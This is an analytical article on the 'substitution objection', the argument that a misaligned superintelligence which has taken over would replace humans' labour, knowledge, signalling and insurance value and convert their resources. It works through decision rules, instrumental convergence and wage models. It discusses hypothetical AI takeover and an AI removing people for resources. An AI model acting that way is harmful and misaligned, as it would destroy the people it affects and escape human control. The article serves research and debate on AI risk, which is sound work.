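# Could a superintelligence replace everything people have to offer? The substitution objection to keeping humans alive for their usefulness

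## What is the argument that an AI could replace whatever people offer it?

The substitution objection is an argument in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. It concerns a future in which an AI has taken control of the world and does not care what happens to people. Some writers hope that such an AI would still keep people alive because it would find them useful as workers, a source of knowledge, evidence of its good conduct to show other powerful parties, or a reserve in case its machines failed.

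Defenders of the objection reply that being useful would not be enough to keep people alive. They argue that a sufficiently advanced AI could get each of those services using fewer resources from something else, such as robots, recordings or minds of its own design. It could build and run these replacements with the matter and energy that people need to live. The main defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

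A *superintelligence*, in this debate, is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including inventing technology. Its ability to invent matters because many of the proposed replacements for people do not exist yet. An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In a *takeover*, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power without people's agreement. The AI in the argument has a goal unrelated to people, such as the stock example of making as many paperclips as possible, and need not be hostile to them.

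The argument also depends on the distinction between instrumental and terminal value. If a household keeps a dog only to scare off burglars, the dog has *instrumental value*, which is worth as a means to something else, and a cheap and reliable alarm would remove the reason for feeding it. If the household loves the dog, the dog has *terminal value*, which means the family wants it for its own sake and would still want it after buying an alarm. The objection challenges the hope for *instrumental preservation*, which means that people, like the guard dog, stay alive because they are useful and not because anyone cares about them.

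### From atoms to trading partners

The objection grew out of one sentence in Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that exists in a draft dated 31 August 2006. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things by placing individual molecules. The AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, because it could rearrange the matter of the solar system directly. In the printed text, it "neither hates you, nor loves you, but you are made out of atoms", for which it has other uses. The more familiar wording, "does not hate you, nor does it love you", probably comes from the draft that Yudkowsky (2007) posted on his website.

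The sentence explained how an AI without ill will could still kill everyone. Almost any large rearrangement of matter is fatal to people unless the AI picks it specifically because it leaves them intact. But the sentence treats people only as raw material, and leaves open whether they might be worth more to the AI alive. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky gives an example of how an AI might reach nanotechnology within about a week, and there the AI does need human help. It designs proteins, orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories, and then has to find at least one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials, after which the person plays no part in the example.

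Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms. In a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted and answered on his blog (Caplan 2016), Yudkowsky wrote that leaving a person alive represents an opportunity cost to a paperclip-maximising AI. An opportunity cost is what the best other use of the same resources would have yielded. Unlike the sentence about atoms, this version allows for the possibility that people are useful to the AI. The disagreement is then about whether what a living person produces is worth more to the AI than what it could make from that person's share of matter and energy.

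In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala was preparing a survey of proposed responses to AI risk. One category, "They Will Need Us", covered claims that AI poses little danger because it will always need something that humans have. He was sure he had often heard such claims, but he had only two sources, so he asked publicly for more. One of the two he had was Samuel Butler's 1863 argument that machines would need people in order to reproduce. The other was the philosopher J. R. Lucas's claim that human minds can recognise the truth of certain mathematical statements that no machine could prove. Lucas's claim is an odd fit for the category, because he was arguing that minds are not machines. Even if he was right, this would affect how an AI treated people only if the AI had some pressing use for those statements.

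In his request, Sotala drew a useful distinction between two arguments. He was looking for arguments that destroying humanity would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable. He already had enough citations for the argument that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them. Either argument can hold without the other. A trading partner may be worth dealing with even if it is quite replaceable, as most shops are to most customers. Holding something irreplaceable, meanwhile, may not put a party in a position to trade, because the stronger side can take what it wants by force.

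In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argued that expecting AIs to keep humans for the gains from trade assumes that the AIs lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans, replace them with a better trading partner, and trade with that partner instead. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks.) Their example was Britain's working horses, whose numbers fell steeply once the internal combustion engine could do the same jobs. The textbook case for trade asks whether two given parties would both gain from an exchange, but Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that one party might be able to choose who the other is.

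Yudkowsky wrote up the objection for Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and mathematics. Soares took it up again in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), partly as a reply to the essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*. He argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into an even better trading partner. In a footnote, he adds that the replacement might be a drone that never asks for payment. He responds to the point that humans have not killed all the cows by saying this is largely because nobody yet knows how to take a cow apart and reassemble the pieces into something more useful. He thinks the cow population might collapse too once laboratories can grow meat well. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it also shows how much of the argument depends on technology that the AI would still have to develop.

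The most recent restatement is *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It argues that an AI would bother keeping humanity only if people were the *best* way of achieving something the AI wants, not merely a good way. It supports this with two examples from existing AI. A human and an AI playing chess together do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, and doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often diagnose less accurately than the AI does by itself. These examples show that human judgement can make a result worse even when it requires no resources. However, they concern tasks where only the quality of the answer matters, so they have little bearing on a service such as standing by in case the machines break down.

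The supplement also responds to the idea that human advice would remain valuable because people see things differently from machines. It argues that even if varied perspectives help a superintelligence, it could design AI minds that differ from one another far more than humans do and use much less energy. The supplement further claims that people who expect AI to find humanity useful started from an outcome they would like and then looked for reasons an AI might want it too. That may well be true of some of them, and it is a reason for suspicion, but a conclusion reached by wishful thinking can still be correct. The only way to find out is to look at the particular services that people are supposed to provide.

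### Four things people might offer

Four services come up repeatedly. The oldest is *labour*, which goes back at least to Butler and which the biophysicist Gregory Stock now champions. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, Stock (2026) imagines the private reasoning of a fairly dim AI. It decides to have humans build power plants, manufacture chips and mine rare earths (too messy a job for robots), while letting them believe that all of this was their own idea. Stock jokes that people already do these things eagerly and at low cost, so an AI would have no reason to get rid of them.

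The extract then describes how an AI could get rid of people if it wanted to, which is in tension with the first part. The AI waits a century while people mass-produce intelligent robots and train them to do everything humans now do. Then it switches itself off without warning, lets civilisation collapse, and restarts with the machinery nearly intact. Stock finds this ending implausible because he sees no motive for it. But in describing the means, he concedes what the objection needs on labour, that people could be persuaded to build their own replacements. His remaining argument is about motive, and much of it rests on his view that an AI would prefer the cold vacuum of space to a wet planet.

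The second service is *knowledge*. An AI that expects to meet alien civilisations, or wants to understand how it came to exist, might study humanity as its only example of a species that evolved and then built AI. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term consequences of AI, made this point briefly in a comment under Soares's post, writing that an AI with no concern for people could still find them instrumentally valuable for science.

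Shulman's comment also mentions uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond, which is the basis of the third service, *signalling*. By sparing people, an AI would give others evidence about how it treats the weak. Those others might be aliens, or humans and AIs elsewhere who are deciding how to treat agents like it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one version in the same comments. People who want to survive could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won could not rule out being in such a simulation. In his reply, Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But a stored brain state is not a living person, so the AI could still substitute stored copies for living people.

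The last service is *insurance*. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reportedly suggested in an interview that people serve as a backup system, because if every machine disappeared, they would eventually build superintelligence again. Stock similarly mentions people as "insurance for an unanticipated crisis". Unlike the other services, insurance would not require people to be good at anything in normal times. They would only have to survive whatever destroyed the machines and then be willing to rebuild them.

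### What the objection does not cover

The objection applies only to people's instrumental value and has no bearing on whether an AI might care about them for their own sake. Soares illustrates this with horses, which are still around because some people like them, even though engines now do most of their work. He accepts that an AI would not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy whatever it could build from their parts, but he thinks nobody knows how to produce such an AI.

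Several readers took Soares's post as a complete argument that everyone would die, and he corrected this more than once in the comments, by his own account "with some exasperation". He wrote that the post explains why an AI that is utterly indifferent to people would kill them. The conclusion that everyone will probably die also requires an argument that AI is unlikely to care about people at all, which he had not tried to make in the post. Christiano, whose comment had started the exchange, had already called this missing argument the real crux, because leaving people alive would take so few of a superintelligence's resources that a very slight preference could decide whether it did so.

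The objection also doesn't answer every hope that people could survive alongside an AI indifferent to them. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson in which humans and AIs live under one legal system that serves the interests of both. In the version they take from the economist James Miller, humanity could then "retire". Younger people could in principle band together and seize the wealth of the old, who no longer produce anything, but they do not, and AIs might likewise leave humanity its savings. This hope depends on property rights, not on people being irreplaceable. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that it would hold up, because AIs might see no reason to keep people who had lost nearly all their power, and much cleverer AIs could trick people out of their assets through legal trades.

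The two kinds of value are also harder to separate than they appear in the guard dog example. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *resembling* humans. Such an AI might replace actual people with a version it liked better, much as humans who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals don't suffer. Soares does not count being replaced in this way as survival.

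## How does the argument run, step by step, and what must it assume?

In Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, Yudkowsky begins with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reason to use many of the same means. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and an AI whose goal is to prove theorems could both use more energy and computers, and both would achieve less if someone switched them off. Yudkowsky argues that kindness to people is generally not one of these widely useful means.

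Yudkowsky compares two policies, or complete plans of action. The first, π₁, treats people well and produces some paperclips. He claims that there will generally be a second, π₂, that does not treat people well and produces more paperclips. The AI is not looking for reasons to be kind, so it will not stop at π₁ and is "going to keep looking until it finds" π₂. He applies this argument to two proposals, that the AI should trade with people and that it should let them go on gathering life experience. For each, he names a replacement that he thinks would do better.

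Part of this is true by arithmetic. The AI's options include every policy that spares people, so its best option overall must produce at least as many paperclips as the best one that spares people. A requirement to spare people can therefore never raise the number of paperclips. But it might not lower the number either, since the best policy overall might be one that spares people. When Yudkowsky writes "generally", he is claiming that it usually won't be, which is a claim about engineering and resources that arithmetic can't settle.

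He suggests some exercises to illustrate the claim. One is to work out how many paperclips an AI could make by converting every galaxy within reach, and then ask how a policy that keeps people could beat that number. Another is to forget about minds and imagine a time machine that emits whatever signals lead to the most paperclips, since nobody would try to persuade a time machine of anything.

Both exercises are good at exposing arguments that amount to pleading with the AI, but they also remove its uncertainty. The galaxy figure is what the AI gets if everything goes well, and some of the services in question, such as insurance, are supposed to make that more likely. The time machine already has the right answer, while a real AI would have to act on predictions. An agent that might be wrong can have reason to keep things that an infallible one would throw away.

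In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader claim that "happy, healthy, free people" are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. The adjectives extend the Arbital argument, because even an AI that had a use for people might have no use for their happiness or freedom. Being the best tool for a job would therefore not guarantee people a life worth having. The word "almost" leaves room for exceptions, and being the best solution to a single problem would be enough for people to survive as useful, if that problem mattered enough to the AI.

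### From two policies to a decision rule

Neither text specifies how much better π₂ has to be. The earlier paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) comes closer. It models a universe split into regions, and in each region the agent can take actions that use up or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and picks the plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total.

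They then prove that every optimal plan extracts resources from such a region if two conditions hold. There must be a way of extracting resources that yields at least as much as it uses, and the resources gained must let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them. They also prove that an agent that cares a little about the region will still extract resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could affect its score.

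The theorems don't show that the agent would remove the people living there, because they count any action that yields new resources as extraction, including buying goods from the inhabitants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach that conclusion by also assuming that a powerful enough agent could gain far more by rearranging the region than by trading with its inhabitants. In their model, the agent keeps trading only as long as it gains more from trade than it would from taking.

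A simple rule shows what this extra assumption has to deliver. It uses four quantities, all measured in whatever the AI wants and added up over the whole period it cares about:

- H is what the resources that people live on yield if people use them, counting only goods that something else could also supply.
- S is what the same resources yield if the best replacements use them.
- K is the conversion cost, the one-off cost of removing people and putting their resources to another use.
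- L is the value of any non-substitutable goods that the AI would lose along with the people. A non-substitutable good is one that only the original living people can supply, because their being those people is part of what is wanted.

An indifferent AI removes people only if S − H, its gain from replacing them, is greater than K + L, its loss from doing so. The following table uses invented numbers.

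| Case | H | S | K | L | S − H | K + L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People supply nothing irreplaceable | 2 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 38 | 10 | Removal |
| People supply a valuable irreplaceable good | 2 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 38 | 40 | People stay |
| Replacements are only somewhat better | 2 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 | People stay |

In the last case, the AI can replace people entirely with substitutes that produce more than four times as much, but it still leaves people alone because it would lose more by switching than it would gain. Showing that S is larger than H is therefore not enough to defend the objection.

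The middle case protects people less than it seems to, because the AI could also keep only some of them. Suppose that a tenth of the population, living on a tenth of the resources, could supply all of the irreplaceable good, and that the other quantities shrink in proportion. Keeping everyone gives the AI 32 (H plus L), and removing everyone gives it 30 (S minus K). Keeping only the tenth gives it 57.2, which is 36 from the resources it converts, minus 9 for the conversion, plus 0.2 from the remaining people and 30 from the irreplaceable good. An irreplaceable good therefore protects only as many people as it takes to supply it, which is Yudkowsky's point about searching applied to the rule itself.

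The rule has no term for terminal value. If an AI cared about people for their own sake, that value would also go on the right-hand side.

### What the argument assumes

For the left-hand side to win, five things have to be true:

1. The AI has wide freedom to design replacements, so that S can be well above H.
2. Conversion is affordable, so that K doesn't swallow the gain.
3. The resources are contested, meaning that the AI has a use for the matter, energy and land that people live on.
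4. The goods that people supply can be described without mentioning people, which keeps L close to zero.
5. The AI searches for the best option and acts on what it finds.

The most basic objection to the first of these is that intelligence can't override physics. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that more thinking won't get around the laws of thermodynamics or the speed of light. He thought that "dry" nanotechnology, molecular machinery that works outside the watery conditions of a living cell, is probably impossible or at least out of reach from where we are now. He expected a long, destructive war fought with ordinary technology instead. Others in the thread replied that an AI could engineer living organisms, since biology already shows that self-copying molecular machinery can exist.

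The substitution objection can hold without nanotechnology. A replacement only has to do a particular job better than people do it with the same resources, and for some jobs an ordinary robot or computer might be enough. But the premise then has to hold for each job separately. Another commenter pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on about 20 watts, so physics allows that much intelligence for that little power. That efficiency also makes people hard to beat. A machine that needed 2,000 watts to think as well as von Neumann could easily be less efficient than he was, depending on how much of the farmland and other support a person needs is counted.

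Conversion uses energy, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind projects such as solar panels, which later return the energy used to build them. They cite an estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that living matter holds about another 100 million joules per square metre. They think it implausible that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yields, because humans already extract a surplus from it so easily.

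The living matter holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and the AI could burn it only once, so any lasting gain would have to come from the land and the sunlight. These figures mostly measure what the AI would gain rather than K. K includes overcoming any human resistance, building the new machinery, and the risk that something goes wrong. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't estimate K, which might be small for an AI that has already taken over.

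Removal may also close off options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could leave an agent with fewer options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. The value of those lost options belongs in L in the rule. That value depends on whether the AI could later bring people back, or make other agents that would do just as well.

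### Would it need these resources, and these people?

The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundant energy elsewhere is irrelevant, because the AI can take both the asteroids and the Earth. Soares makes the same reply in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he writes that all that matters to the AI is whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract.

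The reply works for an AI that always has a use for more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume this in their "Bit Universe" example, where each region is a row of cells and each cell is set to 1, set to 0, or spent. The agent can burn a cell for one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to switch a cell from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent burns all the cells, except possibly one, in a region it doesn't care about, as long as the other regions start with enough 0s for it to work on. Without that condition, it might have no use for the energy. Whether a real AI would run out of uses for resources before it took the land people live on depends on its goal. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would always have a use for more.

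The fourth premise is about how to describe what people supply. If they supply "good advice", anything that gives equally good advice can replace them. If they supply "advice from a human", an AI could still meet that description by growing new humans or keeping a handful. Only a description like "advice from these particular humans" rules out every substitute. A collector who wants an original painting won't accept a perfect copy. Similarly, if a third party wanted to deal with the actual people of Earth, those people could have a value that no replacement would have.

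The goal of making paperclips obviously passes this test. A real AI's goals might not all pass, because companies train their systems on human writing and human approval, which might produce goals that refer to people in some way. A loose reference might not help much, since Soares worries that such an AI would prefer a redesigned version of people. How much it helps depends on how precisely the goal specifies people, which nobody knows how to predict.

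### Does the AI have to look for the best option?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that any agent could carry out the search the argument describes. His reason is the *frame problem*. The number of ways events could unfold after an action grows so fast that no computer could go through them all, even if it used every particle in the universe. An AI that set out to eliminate all obstacles to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and software bugs, find a strategy against each, and check how the strategies interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal gets rid of the termites but brings rust. Heylighen argues that living things cope because evolution gave them many, often inconsistent, values, which rule out most options before they start to deliberate.

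Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, requires much less of the agent. It can have limited abilities, as long as it always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips, out of those it has evaluated. This is a good reply to the claim that the search is impossible. The AI doesn't have to go through every policy to find π₂, and people have already thought of using human atoms for something else, so the idea isn't obscure. Part of Heylighen's objection remains, because judging the option correctly could be hard. The AI would have to predict the effects of an enormous and irreversible change, and it might wait if it was unsure. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

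An agent might also stop once it finds something good enough, which economists call *satisficing*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea of building such machines to Herbert Simon in 1956. People would survive if π₁ passed the agent's threshold and the agent found it first, but the agent would accept π₂ just as readily if it found that first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that one sure way to pass a threshold is to build a second, powerful AI that pursues the goal without that limit.

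Perhaps the AI would have no single goal. Thorstad separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from "power is useful" to "AI will seize power". It weakens the substitution objection less, because that objection starts from an AI that is indifferent to people. An AI with a hundred goals, none of which favours people, would lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank, and S would be a more complicated sum.

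Thorstad and Heylighen both doubt that such an indifferent AI will come about, citing the behaviour of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Heylighen claims that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds. But a chatbot's answer about what it would do in an imagined situation is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do. Soares had already replied to a similar argument in 2023 that a model's skill at predicting how a caring person sounds is little evidence of whether it cares. The substitution objection also concerns only an AI that does not care about people.

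Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a mess. In a 2023 post that a commenter quotes in the forum thread *seeking feedback on a critique of the paperclip maximizer*, he calls them "spaghetti-code" with no clearly separate goal. The commenter explains that Soares expects them to become organised around some goal later. The Arbital page on *instrumental convergence* has an analogy that fits this view. Two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks can lead them to odd solutions. So the fifth premise may well be false of early systems, and the argument depends on it becoming true of them later. The commenter challenges critics to explain why that change is unlikely or how people could interrupt it. The challenge is fair, but the defenders haven't proved their side either.

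### One AI or many

Several commenters under *But why would the AI kill us?* objected to the word "the" in "the AI". One agreed with Soares if a single AI runs the world, but thought that unlikely. Another replied that several AIs could divide everything among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations. A third compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered everyone else. The first commenter answered that coordination is hard for anybody, and that AIs might find it no easier to make deals with each other than with humans.

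The decision rule shows why the number of AIs matters. In the invented case where people stay because L is 30, suppose that three AIs share that benefit equally, 10 each, and one of them controls the land that people live on. If that AI removes people, it gains 38, spends 10 on the conversion and loses its own 10 of the shared benefit. Its net gain is 18, but the three AIs together lose 2. The other two would lose 20 between them, so they could give the first AI 19 to leave people alone, and all three would be better off than if it removed them. People's survival then depends on whether the AIs can make that bargain and trust each other to keep it.

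The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the usual list of convergent means has an exception when other agents respond to an agent's goals. An AI would normally protect its goals from change, but it might change them so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. Such an AI might pass up π₂ even when it would gain from it. That would help people only if they, or someone who cared about them, had been party to a contract.

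Conflict among powerful AIs could also make things worse. Christiano wrote in the comments that it was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster barely matters to a whole society, but in a war it can decide which side ends up with most of the resources. A war could therefore make S in the rule very large for a short time.

### Has anyone shown that something better exists?

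Another objection is that the argument's central claim is only an assertion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligences but no testable ones about earlier systems. They were writing about the case for misalignment, but the same objection applies here. "There is a better replacement for people" is a claim that something exists. One working example would prove it, but no number of failed attempts would refute it, because a defender can always say that a superintelligence would find what humans have missed. Defenders can reduce the problem by naming a specific replacement for a given service, because engineers can then at least ask what it would need and cost.

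Yudkowsky and Soares do give a general argument in the supplement. They write that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does anything else than scenarios in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation. But counting scenarios is a poor guide to which are likely. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. One could say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody concludes from this that the cookies are probably poisoned. Thorstad makes a similar point about helping an old lady across the street. He could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

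Counts of outcomes also depend on how the outcomes are divided. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who show that under most ways of shuffling an agent's values among outcomes, the agent would avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state while staying on leads to many. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. By the same method of counting, most agents would then choose Dreamland. Someone could likewise divide "a flourishing human civilisation" into a billion different civilisations and get a different total.

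Researchers who work on convergence can make "most goals" precise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a "random agent", whose goals are drawn at random from every possible way of assigning values to outcomes. But companies don't make AIs by drawing goals at random, so applying a result about random agents to trained ones takes a further argument.

The substitution objection doesn't have to rely on counting goals. An AI that is indifferent to people and wants good advice would choose its adviser on performance, from a huge range of possible designs. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce on Earth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that had also made them the best possible advisers to a superintelligence. This seems to me a much better argument than the one from counting goals, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the best design in advance.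 It is weaker for services close to what evolution shaped people for, such as staying alive without machines. It also leaves out the effort of switching from people, who already exist, to a design that would have to be developed first.

### Whose reasoning is motivated?

Yudkowsky's Arbital page discusses the people who make hopeful arguments as much as the AI. He compares them to an employee who tells the boss that a raise would be good for the company. If the boss suggests that new computers might be even better for it, the employee quickly concludes that computers aren't so important. Yudkowsky cites the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who observed that deceiving others often begins with deceiving oneself. The employee will find out if the boss rejects the argument, but people who make hopeful arguments about AI can't yet see an AI reject theirs.

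The supplement's charge of wishful thinking is much the same, and people who expect extinction can fall into the same habit. They can devise ingenious replacements for people while giving little thought to what those replacements would require.

Shulman raised this kind of concern with Soares directly. He wrote that people who care little about the distant future can be moved by the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, which helps persuade them to do what Soares wants. Soares therefore needed, in Shulman's view, to check the claim as carefully as he would if it were inconvenient for him. Soares denied misleading anyone, but said he had given these questions limited attention.

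MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) offers a sensible standard for such disputes, though there the people under suspicion were those who worry about AI. It questions how much anyone can learn about the outside world by studying human psychology. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost their money. They would have bet better by looking at the engineering. If this is a reason not to dismiss the arguments of people who fear AI, it is also a reason not to dismiss those of people who hope to be useful to it.

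Yudkowsky's last exercise is to study evolutionary biology. Before the 1960s, he writes, biologists often argued that natural selection would produce pleasant results, such as animals that limit their own breeding to spare the environment. They had to learn not to make such arguments just because they liked the result. But natural selection does sometimes produce self-sacrifice. Soares mentions monkeys that will give up their lives for about two children or eight cousins, and the mechanism is that relatives carry the same genes. Anyone who proposes a use for people needs to identify a similar mechanism that would make L large or keep S small for that particular service. The claim that people are replaceable also needs support, by naming the replacement and estimating the resources it would require.

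## Could human labour stay worth the resources that people use?

The usual economic argument for keeping humans alive because they are useful is that a worker can be worth trading with even if the other party is better at every task. This principle, called *comparative advantage*, goes back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. A party has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less of other goods to do that job than its partner would.

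### A worker who is worse at everything

Suppose one AI unit, a robot plus the computer that runs it, can make 100 parts or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make 1 part or do 4 repairs. The AI is 100 times as fast at making parts and 25 times as fast at repairs. But in the time each takes to do one repair, the AI could have made a whole part and the person only a quarter of one. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs.

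Say the AI needs 50 repairs an hour. On its own, it spends half of each hour on repairs and makes 50 parts in the other half. If the person takes over four of the repairs, the AI has time to make four more parts, for a total of 54. The person could have made only one part in that hour, so both gain at any wage between one and four parts. This gives an indifferent AI a good reason to hire people instead of ignoring them.

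But the AI has a third option. A person needs food, and growing food takes land, sunlight, water and machinery. Suppose the AI could instead use those resources to run half of another AI unit, which would make 50 parts an hour.

| What the AI does | Repairs per hour | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the person | 50 | 50 |
| Trades with the person, before paying a wage | 50 | 54 |
| Converts the person's upkeep into half an AI unit | 50 | 100 |

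In the decision rule from the previous section, H is 4 parts an hour and S is 50. Even if the person works for nothing, the AI gives up 46 parts for every hour it trades instead of converting. If the conversion cost K were 10,000 parts, the AI would recover it in about nine days.

This is consistent with Ricardo's theorem, which takes the trading parties and what each owns as given. In his example, England and Portugal could choose what to make and what to exchange, but neither had the option of taking the other's land to expand itself. When one party has that option, trading with the other can be more profitable than ignoring it but less profitable than replacing it.

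In this example, the person is worth keeping only if the resources for their upkeep could run less than one twenty-fifth of an AI unit. Better AI makes this condition harder to meet. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both tasks, the person's four repairs still free only enough AI time to make four parts, but half an AI unit now makes 500. The gain from trade stays the same, while the output given up to keep the person rises tenfold.

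Commenters on Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* (2025), an essay that defends the future of human wages, made the same point about energy use. A person cannot live on much less than 100 watts, and one commenter imagined AIs that ran on 10 watts and did everything better. Another pointed out that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a new worker but perhaps 20 minutes to start another copy of an AI. Standard examples of comparative advantage assume a fixed number of workers, which is reasonable for people over a few years but not for software.

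The comparison in watts makes people look more efficient than they are, because it counts the energy in food and not the sunlight that falls on the field. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a figure of about 116 watts for the average sunlight on a square metre of land. Solar panels that captured a fifth of that would need less than five square metres to supply 100 watts, while feeding a person takes hundreds of square metres even with intensive farming. An advanced AI might narrow this gap by making food in factories, so the resources needed to support a person could change, but the AI would have to value people's work enough to build the factories.

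Copies of an AI also need hardware. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. AI labour is therefore still scarce, and a person who frees some of it for other work provides something valuable. That scarcity helps people only until the AI builds more chips.

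### Wages after full automation

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem, in which people keep their property and markets set their pay. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work if it has enough *compute*, or computing resources, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In his model, the amount done of any kind of work is

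X = L + Q/α

Here L is human labour, Q is the compute that the economy assigns to the job, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human labour. Because the two terms are added together, each unit of human labour saves exactly α units of compute. Restrepo shows that wages eventually settle at or below the value of the compute a worker can save. In the example above, the person does one twenty-fifth of the work of an AI unit, and their upkeep could take the resources of half a unit. At Restrepo's wage, they would earn at most 8 percent of their upkeep.

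He also explains why specialisation breaks down. Some work, likely including energy production and science, is a *bottleneck*, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. If AIs did some of the bottleneck work and left the rest to people, the AIs' output would grow with their compute while the people's output stayed the same, and the shortage of human work would limit growth. It would therefore be worth using compute to do the human jobs too. Other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, is *supplementary*, meaning that growth can continue without more of it. People may keep some of those jobs, but only because their wages are too low for automation to be worthwhile.

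Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that the whole economy might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. He concludes that if half of humanity stopped working, nobody would miss their labour.

Restrepo's other, more hopeful conclusion is that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. His proof is that workers could set up a "no-AGI zone" and keep producing as before, so an efficient economy must pay them at least what they could make there. He notes that the proof fails if production depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. The substitution objection describes such a case, since people and machines both need the land. But Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too, which would make the competition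 less severe.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that one could read Restrepo's model as a formal version of the hope that an AI would keep people because its own time is valuable. This is a fair reading, but the model takes the number of people as given and leaves out the resources needed to keep them alive. A positive wage in the model therefore shows that people produce something, but not that they produce more than an AI could with those resources.

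Matthew Barnett deals with upkeep directly in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). His model is a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land or anything else that nobody can make more of, and A is the level of technology. The wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AIs can do everything that people do, then building AIs adds to L. Investment can raise K at the same pace, but W stays fixed. With the invented values a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, multiplying both labour and capital by a thousand raises output about 500-fold and cuts the wage by about half.

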